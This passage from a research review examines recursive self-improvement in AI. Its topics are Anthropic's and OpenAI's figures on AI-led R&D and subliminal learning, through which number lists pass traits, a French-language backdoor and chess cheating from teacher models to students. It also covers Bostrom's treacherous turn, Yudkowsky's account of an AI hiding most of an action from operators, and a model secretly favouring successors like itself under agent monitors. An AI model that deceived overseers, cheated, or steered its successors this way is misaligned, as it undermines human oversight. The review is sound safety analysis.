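Yudkowsky agreed that these factors mattered but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought that this and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He reasoned that a better brain improves all later thinking, while a better computer mouse makes a programmer only slightly faster. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. In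 *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky also argued that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and he doubted that a thousand scientists exchanging papers could match one mind that had read all the papers and could connect their contents directly.

Engelbart's story supports the bottleneck version within a single project, because his tools did little to help his team build their successors. It counts against that version over a longer period, because other people took up the mouse and hypertext, and today's AI researchers use the descendants of both every day. Similarly, a weak AI could make little difference to its own developer but a large difference to the field if the improvements spread.

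### Building each system afresh

The fresh-start version of the argument is that a trained network's parameters contain any goals it has, so developers who start the next large model from random parameters don't copy those goals across. Participants in the online discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* made a similar distinction. One of them described hard self-improvement, in which an AI changes its architecture but keeps its memories and goals, and an easy kind, in which model A trains model B from scratch.

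But even if a new network starts from random parameters, its training data, training code, tests and the judgements that reward it may all come from earlier systems. For example, if an older model grades a new model's answers and always gives higher scores to longer ones, the new model will learn to write at length even though the two share no parameters.

Conventions can also outlast the systems that introduced them. Soares argued in 2017 that small early mistakes can make AI very hard to align, and compared them to a choice that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s. In C, a special character marks the end of a piece of text, and the program doesn't store the text's length. Programs that mishandle the marker can read or overwrite memory they shouldn't. Programmers kept the convention as they wrote new programs, and it was still a major source of security flaws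 decades later.

Whether a flaw lasts depends on how much of it each generation passes on. As an illustration, if each generation keeps half of a bias, only about 3% remains after five generations, compared with about 59% if each keeps 90%. Fresh starts therefore leave earlier systems with little effect on later ones only if each start removes a large part of what came before. Developers might also remove an inherited flaw deliberately, if they can find it.

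Some theorists think the first powerful systems might have little in common with the language models that came before them. In 2021 Yudkowsky described gradient descent as memorising huge numbers of shallow patterns, and thought that a more deeply general kind of AI might work differently. But researchers would probably use language models while developing this new kind of AI, so those models could still influence it through code or data.

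### Why human level is a poor dividing line

Both versions assume that one can tell which systems are below human level. This is hard because AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. Yudkowsky himself remarked that when primates began to think deeply, they could not write code as well as Codex, a 2021 OpenAI programming model, or do precise arithmetic. An AI that acquires general reasoning may already be far better than people at some tasks and still worse than a chimpanzee at others.

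Suppose an AI does 95% of the work of AI research a hundred times faster than people but can't judge which experiments are worth running. It is below human level in the sense used here, yet by Amdahl's law it speeds up research almost 17 times. Another AI that can do every part of the work, but only at human speed and at a higher cost than employing people, has reached human level and might change very little. If human level instead means matching people on an average of many tasks, an AI could reach it by doing well at medicine and law while contributing almost nothing to AI research.

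*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) avoids the problem by asking about acceleration directly. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The paper distinguishes this from full automation, which may not be enough to sustain acceleration, though some writers have treated it as sufficient. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of its ability doubles its research speed. If the last doubling took a year and the next needs four times as much research, the next will take two years, so progress slows even though no people are involved. If each doubling instead needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next will take nine months and the one after that less than seven.

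An acceleration could also sustain itself for a while with people still involved, since the definition allows a constant number of human researchers. But under Amdahl's law, automating a fixed share of the work can speed up research only to a fixed limit, so AI would have to take over more and more of the remaining work to keep research accelerating. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats recursive self-improvement as a range, from people doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. It therefore seems more useful to ask what share of the research AI does, and what it passes on to later systems, than whether it has reached human level.

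### Can both claims be true?

The little-effect view conflicts with one account of how AI will become powerful. On that account, a modest AI rewrites itself repeatedly until it passes human level, so a system below human level is the most important influence on everything that follows. But a very powerful AI that optimises itself need not have become powerful that way. People could bring AI to human level mainly by optimising it from outside, and it might then take over its own improvement. Yudkowsky's remark that the real takeoff begins once an AI can do AI theory fits this sequence, although he thought the cascade might start earlier.

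Either claim could also be false, and the most useful safety work depends on which combination holds.

| Will a very powerful AI optimise itself? | Do systems below human level shape later ones? | Most useful work now |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Theory of stable goals and trust in successors, and preparation for the first system able to do AI research |
| Yes | Yes | The same theory, along with checks on what present models contribute to their successors |
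| No | Yes | Checks on AI-written code, training data and tests, and on how flaws spread through them |
| No | No | Methods that align each new model independently of earlier ones |

If both claims are true, removing a minor bias from a present model does little for the distant future, and researchers may get only one chance to prepare the system that matters. Even then, if that system's training included judgements by weaker models, a slight distortion from them could become permanent, because an agent that protects its goals, as Omohundro expects, will protect whatever goals it has when it becomes able to do so. The more confident someone is that powerful AIs will preserve their goals, the stronger the evidence they should want that nothing harmful passes from one generation to the next.

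If weak systems do shape later ones, safety work can proceed one generation at a time. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Christiano says he wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when building them. He contrasts this with MIRI's aim to guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. His aim makes sense only if good work on one generation carries over to the next.

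Present systems may also be worth studying even if they have no influence on later ones. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse if they are going to use the same materials. Similarly, if developers train powerful AI by roughly the present methods, the failures of present systems are evidence about later ones.

### Will the informative failures come early?

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, relied on this kind of evidence in 2017 when deciding how much to support MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design. MIRI argued that developers who don't understand reasoning at a basic level will make mistakes they can't foresee, and that even small ones could be catastrophic in an advanced system. Dewey replied that if such mistakes are numerous, some will probably cause failures in earlier, less dangerous systems. Researchers thinking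 about alignment would notice these failures and could then develop whatever theory they needed. He thought it less likely that no such failures would appear until AI had an extremely large impact.

This was one of several reasons why he thought MIRI's programme had only about a 10% chance of being very helpful. He also thought it was more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted some of the theoretical work to continue, partly because few others were doing it.

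Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, distinguish two things a theory of agents might achieve. It might let people build at least one advanced AI that they understand, or, more ambitiously, let them predict the behaviour of any AI, however opaque. The first kind of theory helps only if developers choose to build that AI. If they keep training opaque models, researchers would need the second kind, or at least to become generally less confused about how agents work. Critics doubt that precise theories of either kind are possible. Rice and Manheim also find wide agreement that researchers should pursue several approaches at once.

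Christiano also expected early evidence. In the 2019 interview, he said people would learn from how models generalise, from how well simple supervision works, and from the first AI to behave well only so that it could betray them later. Each of these observations requires the failure to appear while people can still correct it.

Dewey acknowledged that some failures will not appear in weaker systems first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. Dewey also accepted that early failures might be too rare, come too late, or have no obvious connection with the missing theory.

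In replies from 2021, Yudkowsky argued that early versions of such a failure could look like good news. An AI that only partly understands its situation may avoid some actions because it expects people to object, and its operators would probably be pleased that it had learned what they disapprove of. A more capable AI might be able to hide 95% of what an action means from its operators, but it won't act if it expects them to notice the remaining 5% and stop it. An AI that can hide everything doesn't face that risk and may act at once, so a small improvement in concealment can produce a large change in behaviour.

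This reply is strongest for failures that depend on an AI's model of its supervisors. It is much weaker for ordinary mistakes, such as learning to seek red things instead of doors, because an AI that doesn't know it has the wrong goal has no reason to hide it. Dewey's argument therefore gives developers good reason to study failures in present systems, but they can infer much less about stronger systems from a lack of observed deception. They would learn more by testing a model when it believes nobody is watching, or by examining its internal reasoning for plans it hasn't acted on.

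## How much do present systems contribute to building their successors?

The bottleneck version of the little-effect view is a quantitative claim, so evidence from existing systems can count for or against it. Some researchers have built small systems that rewrite their own code or choose their own training data, and published how they work. The large AI companies now use each model to help develop the next on a far larger scale, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' published figures.

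### Replacing proof with testing

The theoretical model of a self-improving program is older than any of these systems. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The designer gives it a utility function, along with axioms that describe its hardware and its initial code. A routine inside the program then searches for a proof that

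expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of searching further.

The right-hand side covers all the other rewrites that a longer search might find. So before the machine changes itself, it has proved that waiting for a better change isn't worthwhile, and Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal. The machine can also rewrite the routine that searches for proofs, because that routine is part of its code.

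The demand for proof makes a Gödel machine very hard to build. Suppose a delivery program could switch to a new way of planning routes. An engineer would test it on last month's parcels to see whether the vans would have finished sooner. A Gödel machine would need a proof, so its axioms would have to describe the traffic as well as the code. If its later versions also rely on proof, it may run into the Löbian obstacle. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on AI systems that design algorithms, a workable version was not feasible until powerful language-model agents appeared, and some of the systems built since have dropped the proof requirement.

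*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system that tests changes to its own code instead of requiring proof that they are improvements. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and its scaffolding, the ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools and handles its output. In each round, the system picks parents from an archive of agents. Each parent edits its own scaffolding, and the resulting agent takes a set of programming tests. Agents that can still program join the archive even if they score below their parents, because a low-scoring agent may still lead to high-scoring ones. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test in several programming languages.

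The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from better tools and instructions. The researchers chose the tests and set the rules for maintaining the archive and selecting parents. The agents could not edit these rules.

Later systems relax some of these limits. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. Agents in Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit their own self-modification procedure, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this brought gains in several domains. This is closer to Schmidhuber's design, in which any part of the code can be changed, but it lacks his guarantee that each change is an improvement.

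Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but not its own code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and asks a language model to alter the better ones. An evaluator, typically supplied by the user, then scores the results. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a routine used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up about 5% of the training time. Gemini models had proposed the changes, so one generation made a small contribution to training the next.

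A model can also help change its own parameters. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) tested this on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The researchers selected 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles that a small Llama model could solve after well-chosen extra training. For each training puzzle, the model wrote 15 "self-edits", each specifying how to train it further. The researchers applied each edit to a separate copy of the model, checked whether the copy solved the puzzle, and trained the model to write more edits like the successful ones.

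After this training, 29 of the 40 edits it wrote for the test puzzles (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. There were eight puzzles, with five edits for each. Without any edits, it solved none of them. The gain is large, but the sample is small and the researchers had chosen puzzles that the method could solve.

In principle, a self-edit could be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffolding. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that this makes the range of possible edits so vast that they are hard to construct and evaluate. Both studies therefore let the model choose only training data and settings, while the rule that turns these into new parameters stays fixed.

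How far these systems modify themselves in the sense used here depends on whether they choose the changes themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' system, an agent devises an edit to its own code, but tests outside the agent determine whether the new version is kept. The self-adapting model may not predict anything about itself, since training could teach it to write useful edits by rewarding those that happened to work.

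### Code written by AI

Experiments on this scale can't show how much AI contributes to building the strongest models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic has released the most detailed figures.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines merged into production. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

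The choice of definition has caused disagreement before. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, some articles reported that this had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it had not.

The share of code lines written by AI also doesn't show how much more work gets done. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review became a bottleneck because people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. Claude now also checks every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If people come to rely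 on these checks, AI will influence which code the company accepts as well as what code gets written.

Anthropic also gives each new model code for training a small AI model and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing certain checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so nobody should expect real training runs to become anywhere near 52 times faster. The comparison does show that Claude became much better at a task where someone else sets the goal and the measure of success.

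### What it means for Claude to lead research

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, "leads" corresponds to AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

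An AI can therefore "lead" a project that it didn't choose. For example, if a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and Claude plans and carries out most of the investigation, the work may count as AL4 even though the researcher identified the problem and will decide what to do about it.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings. If these models overrate Claude's work, the figure is too high, though the rise since February could still be real.

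OpenAI made a comparable claim in September in *Research acceleration*, saying that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment, a goal also mentioned in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

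### Can AI do the research itself?

Anthropic gave Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

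Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), got a much less impressive result. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' own authors graded the work. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both results.

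The tasks were different and two papers are a small sample, but much of the gap may exist because Anthropic's agents could use a score to check whether each experiment had helped. Someone working on an open question has to decide what would count as an answer, and may spend days on a line of work before finding out that it produces nothing useful.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the researcher or the model had suggested the better step. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. In another 127 moments, where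 the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Neither sample measures how often researchers go wrong, so these results can't be used to work out how often Claude would choose better overall.

### How much faster is the work?

A company can automate a great deal of its work without developing better models much faster. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In September, Anthropic's document on its model Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

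METR staff then studied the question at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, where they held about 15 interviews and had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models. The main measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so Anthropic has made about two years' progress at the earlier rate in one year.

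Other ways of estimating the effect give very different results:

| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Their output with Mythos Preview and with no AI | 4 times (median) |
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | Their productivity with the best internal model and with no AI | About 12 times (average) |
| Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model | Recent and earlier progress | 1.7 times |
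| METR's index for Anthropic's models, including newer unreleased ones | Progress after and before October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's index with models from all developers | The same | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | Anthropic's pace in October 2026 and between March 2024 and October 2025 | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

The staff polls measure individual output, and METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees answered those polls with little effort, and that faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

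The index may also overstate broader improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers: the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

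Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would, on that guess, have contributed 80% of the increase and raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times its old level, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

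Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though METR says it takes no payment for such work.

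The findings surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Todd had earlier concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

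### A faster pace is not yet a self-sustaining one

Work that Claude led could not have produced this acceleration by itself. If AI had sped up only that 26% of the work, the bottleneck formula would limit the overall gain to about 1.35 times, assuming that this work took up 26% of research time. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which fits the finding that more than 90% of the work involves at least close collaboration with Claude. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's understanding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. METR did hear of signs that this could happen soon.

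Doubling the pace once is also different from accelerating continually. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models the possible feedback from AI to AI research as loops and finds that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose that making AI 1% more capable raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes the next AI 0.8% more capable. The product is 0.4. It plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium, so if it is below 1, the process dies out unless people keep pushing it.

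AI can therefore double the pace while the product is still well below 1, so METR's estimate is compatible with the paper's rough calculation from September 2026. By that calculation, the loops were too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

The paper also distinguishes narrow abilities from broad ones, because AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without improving much at other economically valuable work. In that case, Anthropic's index and scores on its test of training code could both rise. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were similarly uneven, strong at engineering but weak at research.

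Nobody knows how long the loops will keep strengthening. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. In a later comment quoted by thezvi, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The figures rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, and extending that trend is risky, especially as the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

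This evidence bears mainly on the bottleneck version of the little-effect view. If METR's estimate is roughly right, that version is already false at Anthropic, because systems that can't do all the work of AI research have almost doubled the pace at which the company improves its models. At the low end of METR's range, AI would have increased the pace by about a quarter, which a defender could still call modest. The bottleneck version is more plausible as a claim about self-sustaining acceleration, which these systems don't yet seem able to produce. The evidence doesn't affect the fresh-start version, because a model can make its successor arrive sooner without passing on any of its goals.

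### Whose goals does the work serve?

In all these cases, people set the objective by supplying the programming tests, AlphaEvolve's evaluator, the puzzles or the research questions. An agent that speeds up training code may well reason about consequences, since it has to predict which changes will make the code run faster. But it does so because someone asked, and it would presumably work just as hard on weather-forecasting code. It is much like Ngo's planner, which could describe a better planner without wanting one, except that engineers now let the agent carry out much of the plan.

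An AI that was optimising itself for its own goals would behave differently at least sometimes. It might make changes nobody had requested, or favour one version of its successor because that version shared its preferences. The automation figures can't show whether this happens, because a model that secretly preferred successors like itself, and occasionally chose training data accordingly, would have the same share of merged code.

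Anthropic's monitoring could provide more direct evidence. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. That total doesn't show why the agents attempted those actions, and a blocked command may be an ordinary mistake. A second system, for detecting problems that develop more slowly, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. An agent's preference for certain successors would be hard to find this way if each of its choices looked reasonable on its own.

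The difference between AL4 and AL5 therefore matters more for self-optimisation than for speed. At AL5, an AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. It might still choose the problems its developers would want it to, but that would depend on the goals it acquired in training, some of which might come from the models that helped train it.

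## Do later systems inherit goals and flaws from earlier ones?

One argument that earlier systems' goals and flaws have little effect on later ones is that developers train each large model from new random parameters. This argument is right only if few of the old model's goals and flaws come back during training.

### How an earlier model reaches a later one

An earlier model can influence a later one's training in at least five ways:

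- It can write training data, such as worked solutions or sample conversations, or choose which existing documents the later model learns from.
- It can act as the teacher in distillation, where developers train a "student" model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student may copy only the teacher's text, or also the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next words, which carry more information.
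- It can supply AI feedback, by scoring or ranking the later model's answers. Training then strengthens whatever scores well.
- It can write training code and tests. If it doesn't think to test for a flaw, the flaw may go unnoticed.
- It can be the subject of public text. People post their conversations with AI models and write about how the models behave, and developers who collect web pages for the next model may collect these too.

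The last channel doesn't require anyone to decide to use an earlier model, and it could carry a habit from one company's model to another's. It is also hard to study, because much else on the web might explain the same habit.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution describes two of these channels. Claude uses it to write training data and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic says both can be used to train future versions of Claude. Anthropic wants later models to inherit these traits, but if Claude misunderstands part of the constitution, it may write that misunderstanding into the training data too.

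### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest reported case of an unwanted trait spreading across generations is trivial. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and rose again with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of the word. By those figures, "goblin" was about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

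OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned them above answers to the same problem that didn't. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without that personality.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and developers reused model-written answers as examples for further training. The company found many mentions of goblins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI reports no comparison with a GPT-5.5 trained without those examples, so their contribution is unknown.

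The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Developers could filter the data for this flaw because they could search for the word "goblin". A flaw that leaves no recognisable words would be much harder to remove.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that such hidden transfer can happen and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers such as 192, 437, 362. They discarded any reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. Then they trained a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it to name its favourite animal.

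*Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, from the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that when teacher and student both came from GPT-4.1, a student whose teacher favoured owls chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. The researchers found large increases across ten animals and trees. When the teachers had learned harmful behaviour, their students sometimes encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Live Science used one such answer in the headline of Hughes's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026).

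A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line instruction can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits that are harder to produce, again with teachers and students built from the same base model.

| Trait | What the student learned from | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (model before training) |
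| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number lists | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (same student, male names) |
| Trying to cheat at a chess game it can't win fairly | Number lists | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (model before training) |

The French example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The student learned both the behaviour and its trigger without seeing a name or a word of French in its training data. In the chess experiment, students of unmodified or randomly modified teachers cheated no more often than the original model, so training on numbers was not enough to cause the cheating.

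These experiments show that such transfer is possible. For chess and the main French result, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its choices. A student trained only on the chosen numbers also picked up some of the French habit, but needed a dataset 50 times larger. Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much this matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

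### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation that depends on teacher and student starting with the same parameters. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. On any given input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each parameter does. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its parameters move by

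ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, take the dot product of the two:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters. The first controls its liking for owls, and the number lists it produces depend on the sum of the two. Learning to love owls moved the teacher's parameters by (2, 1), which changed the sum by 3. With η at 0.1, imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student's parameters by (0.3, 0.3). The student's liking for owls goes up, although it was trained only to match the numbers.

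If the student started from different random parameters, its first parameter might have nothing to do with owls, and the argument would give no reason to expect transfer. Even with the same starting parameters, the result covers only small changes and doesn't establish that any particular trait will transfer strongly.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how a teacher model passes a preference to a student trained on numbers the teacher wrote. An instruction to love cats shifts a language model's activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, and the student learned a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the trait-related behaviour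 disappeared. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, which would explain why a student built from another model learns little.

### How far does it cross between models?

Early evidence favoured the fresh-start version. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar when they trained a Nemotron model on answers from the Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a student of an ordinary Qwen teacher. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task, so it was able to learn the skill.

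Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) then ran a more systematic test on small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference, and found that transfer between different models does occur but is usually weak.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
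|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, though it makes a large difference. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student models worse at ordinary language.

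Preferences passed between different models more easily when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities. With this method, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a related test with two Pythia models of different sizes, almost none of the preference transferred once they hid the teacher's probabilities for animal names. So some of this transfer has a fairly simple explanation. The training text didn't mention bears, but the student was also trained on probabilities that made "bear" a likelier next word than usual.

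Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model to another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom answers everyday requests. An AI judge that knows the preference then removes answers that seem to hint at it. Student models from other families can still acquire the preference from the remaining answers. Later work found that people and AI judges can often detect traces of the preference in those answers, so the filter probably missed some ordinary clues.

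### Is the effect an accident of one training method?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by training a small adjustment to a model and leaving its original parameters unchanged. The adjustment's rank limits how many directions it can change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when all the parameters were trained. Transfer also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when both training and test conversations opened by calling it ChatGPT, but in 0.9% when the test conversations called it Qwen instead.

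If they are right, subliminal learning should matter little in commercial training that adjusts every parameter. Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. They tuned the learning rate, or step size, separately for each rank and found that transfer simply falls as rank rises. With about 25,800 number lists, a student of rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a student with all its parameters trained did so 3% of the time. But a student with all its parameters trained also acquired the preference when it had far more lists to learn from, though not when the same lists were repeated.

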